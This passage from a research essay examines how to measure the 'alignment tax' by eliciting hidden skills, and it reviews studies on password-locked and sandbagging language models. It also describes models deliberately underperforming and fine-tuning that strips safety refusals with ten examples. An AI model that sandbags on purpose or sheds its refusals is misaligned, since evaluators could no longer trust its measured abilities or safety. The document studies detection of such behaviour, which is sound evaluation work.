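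Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the original safety training survived. But ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse even without earlier safety training, because refusing is a simple behaviour. With the URIAL prompt, which has only three examples, the Llama-2-7b base model scored 4.29 out of 5 for safety. A model that refused everything would also score 100% on a test containing only harmful requests. Running the same ten refusals on the base model would show how much of the 99% came from the earlier training.

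### What hides the old knowledge

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, used similar invented biographies to find out what stops a model from recalling facts it has learned, and when it can recall them again. They split the possible answers to each question, such as a list of cities, in half. People in group A had answers from one half, and people in group B from the other. The model learned about both groups and then trained only on new people.

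When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of B was mostly unaffected, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined. The new data could not have retaught the facts about A, so the model must have kept them through the collapse.

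Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Questions of one type look much alike except for the name, so the model's input for each fact is a mixture:

**input = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part**

The larger α is, the more alike the questions are. Early in training on the new facts, the internal representation of every old fact moves by approximately the same amount:

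**rate of change = −α × average error gradient on the new facts**

The gradient points in the direction that would make the new answers less likely, so subtracting it moves everything towards the new answers. If those are all in B's half, the model starts giving B's answers to questions about A. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for most of the facts about A.

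The facts come back because the network rescales each representation to a fixed length, a step called normalisation. As the shared shift grows, it squeezes the part of the representation that identifies an individual fact. If s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the individual part, the shift grows in proportion to:

**σ × g_shared − s × g_individual**

Here g_shared measures how much the shift helps the model predict the new answers, and g_individual measures how much the individual parts help. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so g_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned about each of them individually, g_individual is positive and g_shared is close to zero, so the expression turns negative. The shift then shrinks and many of the facts about A return. Throughout, smaller changes to individual facts build up and cause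 the slow, lasting loss.

Subtracting the shared shift from the outputs of a full language model trained on the biographies removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues then tested the existing model OLMo 2 1B on real facts it could already recall. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned attributes, such as employers and cities, or on real products whose manufacturers it could not name. Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. A product's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift keeps helping and training never removes it. Removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, but also lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

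Alignment training is probably more like the product case, because its examples all share the assistant's manner, which stays useful throughout. If so, more alignment training alone would not bring back hidden skills. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues studied fact recall rather than alignment, used only one existing model, and compared two sets of new facts that also differed in other ways.

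### Password-locked models

Capability tests usually measure skills such as programming, which are harder to track than a list of birthdays. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid a skill deliberately. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The score with the password measures the model's ability, so anyone trying to recover that ability without the password can see how much is still missing.

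The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers for code and mathematics.

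On the three tasks that need long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from a full written solution than from a single letter, and that the solution is harder to memorise.

"A single demonstration" understates the effort somewhat, because the model went through it between 256 and 1,024 times. The researchers chose the number of passes that gave the best average score on the test problems. They compared only three options, so this can't have inflated the results much. But an evaluator working with a real model would need extra labelled problems to know when to stop, and these belong in the elicitation budget.

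The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their score with the password. On the code explanation task, even good reference answers were not enough, but the locked model recovered almost fully when it trained on answers from the strongest version of itself. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

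Training on examples from one field usually restored performance in others. Training on one category of mathematics problem, such as algebra, fully restored performance in the rest. Training on code also helped with mathematics and vice versa, and examples from one group of MMLU subjects helped with other groups by varying amounts. This generally held even when each field had its own password.

Reinforcement learning, which used no demonstrations and only rewarded correct answers, was less reliable. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best answers and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in writing and explaining code. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved the problems, because there were so few correct answers to reward. It failed almost entirely on models locked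 into producing random tokens. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often fixed this.

These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning. Alignment also comes after pretraining, so the fine-tuned lock seems the better comparison for an alignment tax. But the locked models had also trained directly on good answers to the tasks in the test, which probably made those answers easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that recovery could take many more examples when a skill is hidden by accident, as it would be in most aligned models.

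### When five solved examples beat fine-tuning

A more recent experiment produced almost the opposite result. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of recovering hidden skills, including a prompt with five solved examples and two kinds of fine-tuning. Other researchers had built the password-locked models from Mistral's base and instruction-tuned models. They had also trained the circuit-broken versions to make their internal activity differ when the password is absent, which should make the lock harder to break. The fine-tuning scores are averages of five runs.

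| Accuracy without the password | Five solved examples | Fine-tuning all weights | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Password-locked, from the base model** | 57.8% | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| **Password-locked, from the tuned model** | 51.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| **Circuit-broken, from the base model** | 26.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| **Circuit-broken, from the tuned model** | 28.1% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

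The ordinary password-locked models scored about 18 to 34 points higher with the five examples than with fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues don't explain why, but their methods suggest two likely reasons.

Niyigaba and colleagues probably fine-tuned on too few demonstrations. They used four in their main experiments and seem to have done the same here, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning of the first model in the table. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then tried to recover its MMLU score by fine-tuning. Four demonstrations gave an average of 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 19 points, while sixteen gave 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 2. So the number of demonstrations seems to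 matter a great deal. The demonstrations also came from MMLU, which may not have been the test used for the locked models.

The other likely reason is the design of the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues included a correctly solved example in their MMLU prompts while training the lock, so their model learned to answer badly even after seeing one. If the Mistral models never trained on such prompts, adding five solved examples may make a prompt too different from those that trigger bad answers. Adding the opening of a cooperative reply worked almost as well, at 57.0% and 50.3%, which also suggests that changing the prompt easily gets around this lock. The examples had much less effect on the circuit-broken model made from the base model, where fine-tuning did better by more than 30 points.

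The ranking of the methods also varied when a prompt told the model to underperform. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% with five solved examples, about 9 points more than with full fine-tuning on four demonstrations. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored only 15.6% with the solved examples, against 68.1% with fine-tuning. An evaluator who tries only one method can therefore mistake a suppressed skill for an erased one. Trying both and choosing between them on validation questions is safer.

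### Recovering a skill or teaching it

If an aligned model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the skill instead of recovering it. An evaluator can check this by fine-tuning on too few examples to teach the skill. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement from training on one must draw on something the model already had. The argument is much weaker for behaviours that are easy to learn, such as refusing a request or putting the answer in a box.

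Another check is to train the model in one domain and test it in another. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test was a very strict version of this, because facts about some people, such as their birthdays, contained no information about the others. Skills overlap more than such facts do. If practice in algebra improves a model's geometry, the practice may have recovered both skills or taught something useful for both, so the domains should have as little in common as possible. If training in one domain doesn't improve the other, that doesn't prove the skill is gone, since the training may have removed only part of what was hiding it.

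The most informative way to check whether fine-tuning recovered a skill or taught it is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. Suppose fine-tuning raises an aligned model's score from 50 to 68, and a comparable model without the skill goes from 50 to 53. Most of the 18-point rise is then probably recovery. If the comparison model instead reaches 66, most of the rise is new learning. A suitable comparison model can be hard to find. An early checkpoint from the same pretraining run is a reasonable choice, but it may learn more slowly, which would make new learning look like recovery.

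As a further control, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's bad answers. This should not have improved them, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Although the rise was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, it shows that further training can partly unlock a model even when the examples contain little of the missing skill.

Researchers can also use password-locked models to test a recovery method. If the method can't recover a skill that a locked model is known to have, its failure on an ordinary aligned model is very weak evidence that the skill is absent. Success on a locked model is less conclusive, because deliberately locked skills may be easier to recover than skills suppressed by alignment.

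### Training every model before the test

An evaluator can fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant examples before running a benchmark, instead of working out which skills each model has but doesn't show. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed this method, called train-before-test, in 2024, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026). It addresses the problem that a model may outscore an equally able one because its earlier training included questions similar to the benchmark's.

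According to Wang and Heckel, this removed apparent gaps between newer and older models. A later study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared model rankings on related benchmarks. The rankings often disagreed when the models were tested directly and agreed much better after the training, as we would expect if familiarity with each test's format had been distorting the scores.

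To measure an alignment tax, the evaluator would train the base and aligned models on the task in the same way. This should reduce how far each model's score falls below its ability, but the two shortfalls may still differ. Some of the improvement may also be new skill, so the difference between the models after training may not match the difference before it.

The result can also depend heavily on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Good training data may also not exist. The AIME contest has no official training set, and the training questions supplied with MMLU are mostly about reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

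Wang and Heckel's own version replaces the training set with reinforcement learning on the test questions, but without their answers:

1. The model repeatedly attempts one question with a known answer and gets a reward when it is right. This teaches it the format.
2. It then writes 32 answers to each of the benchmark's other questions. The most common answer serves as the correct one, and the model gets a reward for agreeing with it.
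3. The evaluator tests the trained model on those questions.

This made the ranking of models on GSM8K much more like their ranking on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The correlation between the two rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the one labelled question altered the MATH-500 score by less than a point. Because training on the test questions might have inflated scores, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

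The labelled question can be essential. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a test of diagnosing patients from their records, so its majority answer was unanimous and nearly useless. With both steps, Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. For one small model on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning on a large dataset took 32 times as long. The method is poorly suited to programming because two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority answer means little.

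Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions trained further in mathematical reasoning, so the differences are gains from that training rather than losses from alignment. In published results, the trained 7-billion-parameter models scored on average 27 points higher than the base model. After every model went through the new procedure, the gap almost disappeared. R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead, as it had in Yue and colleagues' tests.

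Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The 27-point gap comes from the original papers, while the later scores come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so some of the change may come from evaluating the base model properly. Testing every model directly under their own settings would separate this effect from that of task familiarity. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which probably held back models that had learned to reason at length.

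The procedure is also a substantial training run. With the settings given for the mathematics tests, the model writes about 38,400 answers in the second step alone, more than Agrawal and colleagues allowed for reinforcement learning in their comparison with GEPA. A base model that catches up after this much training may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned what the other models learned earlier. Rewarding the majority answer can't supply facts the model lacks, and it mostly strengthens answers that are already common, so the training probably sharpened an existing ability. But much of the original reinforcement learning may have worked the same way, and the result doesn't show whether such sharpening counts as a real gain.

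### Fine-tuning can undo the alignment

The main objection to this training is that it may remove the alignment whose effect the evaluator is trying to measure. Suppose alignment lowers a model's score on a chemistry test by 10 points because the model refuses some of the questions. Fine-tuning the model on solved chemistry problems brings the 10 points back but also stops it refusing dangerous requests. The evaluator has shown that the model had kept its chemistry skills. But because the fine-tuned model is no longer aligned in the same way, its higher score doesn't show that a model can keep the original alignment and avoid the loss.

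In Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment, ten examples were enough to end all refusals. Those examples were designed to make the model obedient, and ordinary mathematics problems may weaken refusals much less. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a skill and a safety behaviour are independent just because the training examples never mention safety.

The objection matters less when testing whether alignment training destroyed any knowledge, because any method that recovers the knowledge without teaching it will answer that question. It matters much more when measuring what a developer gives up by releasing an aligned model. In that case, the evaluator should measure the model's refusals and other aligned behaviour before and after the recovery training, and attribute the higher score to the aligned model only if that behaviour persists. Solved examples in the prompt don't change the weights,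 but they can also weaken refusals, so they need the same check.

If the training damages the alignment, the evaluator could try to repair it and then retest the skill. Ten refusals were enough to restore Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score, so the repair may need little data. If the recovered skill remained after the repair, the original loss would have been avoidable. If it disappeared again, that would be good evidence that this form of alignment suppresses the skill, even though the knowledge is still in the weights. Whether such a skill should count in the tax depends on which of the two questions the estimate is meant to answer.

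## Best achievable or default performance

The phrase "alignment tax" refers to three quantities that differ in how much elicitation effort goes into each model. If alignment has suppressed a skill without removing it, the skill counts as a loss in only some of them.

### Three quantities with one name

The invented pair of models scored 40 and 66 by default, and 70 and 72 after tuning. Suppose an evaluator also records their scores after an hour and after a day of work on each.

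| Work on each model | None | One hour | One day | As much as helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 40 | 58 | 67 | 70 |
| **Aligned model** | 66 | 70 | 71 | 72 |
| **Tax** | −26 | −12 | −4 | −2 |

The default tax is −26. It measures what people who type a request and take whatever comes back lose by having the aligned model instead of the base model, and the negative value means they gain. The equal-budget tax is −12 with a budget of an hour and −4 with a budget of a day. A developer with limited time to build a product on one of the two models needs this figure for a budget close to their own. The best-achievable tax is −2, and it measures how the training changed the model's abilities.

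A shortfall is an error only for someone who wants to know the best-achievable tax. A person who never tunes a prompt gets 40 from the base model, so its 30-point shortfall belongs in the default tax. Similarly, a developer with one hour doesn't care that a longer search would have helped the base model more. Some published comparisons, such as METR's study of GPT-4 agents, measure none of the three quantities, because the evaluator tuned the base model but put much less work into it than into the aligned model.

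Whether the two models get equal budgets also depends on whose effort counts. A customer receives the aligned model already post-trained, so the customer's budget starts at zero for both models. The developer paid for that post-training and could have spent the money getting better answers from the base model.

### Adoption and default performance

One reason to worry about the tax is that it may discourage people from using aligned models. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, developed this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He separates three costs:

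- A performance tax is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the researcher time, computation and human feedback that alignment takes. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. For GPT-3 this was about nine months, and OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code.

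Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a less aligned model that does better at what they need. Most customers judge a model by what they get in ordinary use, not by what a week of fine-tuning could bring out, so his argument is about the tax on default performance. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he notes that the products differed in other ways too.

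Leike believed that alignment had made language models easier to use for most purposes, so the alignment tax was clearly negative. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

He would prefer to express a performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If a tenth of tasks need the best of four answers, he puts the tax at 40%. That is right if the four answers come after a failed first attempt, but if the first attempt is one of the four, the extra computation is only 30%. A business can use this percentage more easily than a difference in scores. However, the percentage is undefined when no number of attempts would restore the score, and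 it assumes that someone can tell which answer is best.

Leike also says a performance tax matters much less for AI systems that carry out alignment research, because they don't have to beat a rival product. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept. Such a project could also afford to tune its models heavily, so their default performance would be a poor guide to how well they would perform after tuning.

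*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods inherently make a model more capable. Its main example is RLHF. The essay notes that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, and that the leading companies adopted RLHF largely because they needed it to compete. It also quotes Anthropic's 2022 report that alignment training improved large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability.

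GPT-4's usefulness is good evidence of a negative default tax, meaning that the aligned model performs better than the base model by default, but it is weaker evidence that RLHF gave the model new abilities. With solved examples in the prompt, the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 had almost the same average score on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams. METR found a large gap on agent tasks, but it had done little to elicit the base model's best performance.

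A commenter on the essay objected to using the base model as the baseline. RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the commenter expected the model to become more capable still if raters were told to ignore harmlessness, partly because it would refuse less. The reply was that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than refusals, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. A careless competitor would sell a model trained only to be helpful, not a raw base model, and harmlessness training could still have a positive alignment tax compared with that model.

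Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make today's models more useful on average even if safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) remains harder to build than a dangerous version. The GPT-4 comparison is evidence only about usefulness.

### The base model's missing default

The default tax compares the two models in ordinary use, but hardly anyone uses a base model that way. Most people who work with base models are researchers and developers, who write few-shot prompts or fine-tune the model, and both already count as tuning. The score of 40 in the invented example may therefore describe a use that barely exists.

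Evaluators therefore have to choose a substitute, and the choice can determine the result. Llama-2-7b came close to its tuned version's ratings with the URIAL prompt but fell far short with a bare question, and either prompt could be considered the base model's default. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* describes its main pairing, plain text for base models and the chat template for aligned ones, as the most natural deployment condition. But few ordinary users would end a request with the opening of a data record, as the paper's standard prompt does.

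*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin) discusses ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. A base model that nobody will deploy has no such conditions. Evaluators can still use its default score to answer a hypothetical question if they state it explicitly, such as how well the base model would perform for users if a company put it behind the same chat window.

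Comparing the aligned model with one trained only to be helpful would predict adoption better, because both models would have a real default use. However, the difference would measure only the performance lost to harmlessness training and would leave out whatever a model gains or loses by becoming an assistant.

### Risk, competence and best achievable performance

Default scores are also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because someone who wants to misuse it won't stick to default use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill with very little data and computation, even if a zero-shot test showed no sign of it.

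Suppose refusal training lowers a model's score on a dangerous chemistry test from 70 to 5, and an afternoon of fine-tuning brings it back to 70. The default tax is 65 points, but if neither the base model nor the aligned one can do better than 70, the best-achievable tax is zero. The best-achievable tax is the more important figure for a company deciding whether to publish the model's weights, and zero is bad news because the training was supposed to remove the skill. More precisely, the company needs to know the aligned model's best score, and the difference between the two models only adds whether the safety training removed any of the skill.

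Research on what training changes also needs to look past default behaviour. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does when tested). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to people and image-recognition programs. In one of its opening examples, from psychology, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They therefore do know something about gravity, and their poor motor control had hidden it.

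Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than a failure to speak would have been.

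Sometimes a fair comparison needs different tests for each system. In one study Firestone describes, people's accuracy at recognising objects fell sharply once an image patch got too small, while image-recognition programs' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that people and programs recognise objects in fundamentally different ways, but they had chosen all the patches to suit people. When another team chose patches to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also fell sharply.

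Harding and Sharadin apply this reasoning to language models, arguing that evaluators should compare each model under the conditions in which it does best, including a prompt chosen for it. The evaluation framework HELM uses the same prompts for every model, and its developers defend this by treating the prompt as part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is separate from what a user can do with it. HELM's rule seems reasonable for measuring default performance, and Harding and Sharadin's for measuring ability.

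### When an unshown skill counts

If any prompt were allowed, a model could "solve" a problem by copying the answer from the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's definition is meant to exclude this. They hold that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries", which doesn't require an intention. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change, for instance from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, but stays the same when only the wording changes. If the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the model will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this doesn't count as an attempt because the output won't change with the numbers.

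Harding and Sharadin's procedure scores only the outputs that are attempts. Suppose the invented base model attempts only 60 of 100 questions by default, gets 40 right, and responds to the others by writing more questions. Its score on attempts is 66.7%. If the aligned model attempts 95 questions and gets 66 right, its score is 69.5%. Scoring only attempts shrinks the tax from −26 to −2.8 percentage points without any tuning. However, this score would overstate the ability of a model that attempted only the easy questions, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model makes few attempts.

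On this account, RLHF mostly changes what a model tries to do rather than its abilities. Perfect refusal training is a problem for the account, because a model that no prompt could get to attempt hate speech seems to have lost the ability, even though it might succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could also require the attempt to be practically available, which for a language model means that the model has a reasonable probability of making the attempt.

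Recent papers disagree about how easily a skill must appear before a model is credited with it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to stay well above a baseline across a range of similar questions and prompts. It calls a skill latent if prompting or steering (usually, changing a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if only explicit training can. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sets a minimum probability of success on each task to exclude lucky guesses. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets, including rare ones that appear only in repeated sampling.

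A base model might solve a certain problem once in 200 attempts. Under Li and Liu's definition, the solution is within reach of an evaluator who can draw hundreds of samples, but the model would fail a reliability threshold of, for example, 50%. If training then makes the model solve the problem every time, one paper could report a new capability while another, with the same measurements, could report that the base model already had it.

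### Lower bounds and permitted methods

In a real study, scores of 70 and 72 after tuning would show only that the base model can reach at least 70 and the aligned model at least 72. If the test is marked out of 100, the best-achievable tax could be anywhere from −30 (70 − 100) to +28 (100 − 72). The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound in either direction, so without a maximum mark the tax could take any value.

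An evaluator needs a reason to think that at least one of the scores is near the best that model can achieve. A long search that has stopped finding improvements is one reason, and a stronger one if the same methods have recovered hidden skills from password-locked models.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, run into the same problem in a more formal setting. They measure how much has to be added to a model before it reaches a given score δ on a task T:

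**C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the model θ and scores at least δ on T**

The program includes whatever the evaluator supplies, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. The length of any program that works is an upper bound on the minimum, but a shorter program may exist.

Fine-tuning poses a separate problem because, with enough data and computation, an evaluator could completely overwrite the weights of either model. The base and aligned models normally have the same architecture, so both could then reach the same score, and the alignment tax would be zero whatever the alignment training had done. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights, so they treat the fine-tuned version as a different model. They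 still accept that if a model needs very little fine-tuning to show an ability, the original probably had it, and they suggest using the computation required to measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

A best-achievable tax has no definite value until the evaluator states the permitted methods and their limits. An evaluator might allow any prompt of up to 4,000 tokens, any decoding settings, one attempt per question and fine-tuning on at most 50 examples. The result is an equal-budget tax with a large budget, plus the claim that the search found the best performance possible within that budget.

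### Post-training as elicitation

Some researchers regard post-training as a form of elicitation. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car at the start of a season. The team keeps the chassis and engine but can make the car much faster over the year by improving its aerodynamics and other systems. His example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 in its second version with most of the pretraining unchanged.

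The main objection to the view that post-training draws out existing skills is that it teaches new ones. Lambert mentions OpenMathInstruct 2, where mathematics scores improved with up to 14.3 million training instructions. He replies that most of the improvement came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves far more than supervised training on millions of examples. This suggests that the model already had the skills but doesn't prove it, because a model can also learn something new from a small amount of data.

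Li and Liu explain how training can produce a large gain without adding any new behaviour. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

**q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z**

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model uses a correct method 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for that method and 0 for anything else. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct method by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model then uses the method 96% of the time. With β = 0.2, that figure is only 13%. An evaluator who had tried the starting model once would probably conclude that training created the skill, but one who had tried it 1,000 times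 would have had a 63% chance of seeing the correct method before training.

Li and Liu call this elicitation. They use "creation" for training that adds behaviours the base model could not practically reach, for example by using search, tools or new information. They argue that supervised training and reinforcement learning can each elicit or create behaviours. Real training only approximates the ideal that the formula describes, so the formula shows that reweighting can produce large gains but does not establish that it produced any particular gain.

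If post-training counts as elicitation, it is hard to justify excluding it from the permitted methods. But if the evaluator may apply the developer's own alignment training to the base model and then continue tuning, the base model can do everything the aligned model can, so its best score can't be lower. The best-achievable tax is then zero or positive by definition, and any apparent gain from alignment only means that the base model was under-elicited. This rule works for an evaluator who only wants to know whether alignment destroyed any capabilities, but one who wants to know whether it added any has to exclude training on that scale.

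Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much easier post-training makes it to reach a given score. They tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models on mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Pretrained models could also do well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their scores levelled off. Post-trained models reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

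On those tasks, the base model is far behind at small budgets and much closer at very large ones. It is debatable whether a model that needs a gigabyte of additions already "had" the skill. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program, so a one-line prompt scores near zero even if it took a month to discover. The measure is therefore better suited to studying what a model contains than to planning a developer's time.

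### A tax weighted by use

A company choosing which model to release may want a single score for each model, weighted by how people will use it. If 80% of users take the default and 20% tune the model fully, the invented base model averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46. The aligned model averages 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 72 = 67.2, so the weighted tax is −21.2.

If a share w of users tune, the weighted tax is −26 + 24w, so the aligned model is ahead for any mix of users. If tuning didn't help the aligned model and it stayed at 66, the weighted tax would be −26 + 30w, which turns positive once more than about 87% of users tune.

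This calculation assumes the same mix of users for both models, although people who chose a base model would mostly intend to tune it. If 80% of them did, the base model would average 64, only 3.2 points behind the aligned model, but that average wouldn't reflect the extra work of tuning. The calculation also counts all users equally, although a hospital that tunes a model carefully may matter more than thousands of people asking casual questions.

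Weighting by volume of use doesn't work for assessing danger. If one user in 10,000 fine-tunes the model to cause harm, the best-achievable tax gets a weight of only 0.01% in the average, even though that user may account for most of the risk.

A curve of tax against budget, like the bottom row of the first table, avoids the need to choose weights. Developers can look up the tax at their own budget, while people studying risk or the effects of training can look at the largest budgets. If the tax approaches zero as the budget grows, post-training probably made existing skills easier to elicit. If it levels off well away from zero, post-training probably changed what the model can do. The tax can also change sign as the budget grows, as it did for Yue and colleagues when they allowed hundreds of attempts.

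Readers who know how people use the models can calculate a weighted tax from the curve of alignment tax against elicitation budget, but they can't recover the curve from the weighted tax. The curve takes more work because the evaluator has to tune both models at every budget. Even at the largest budgets, the measured tax is the difference between two lower bounds on best achievable performance.
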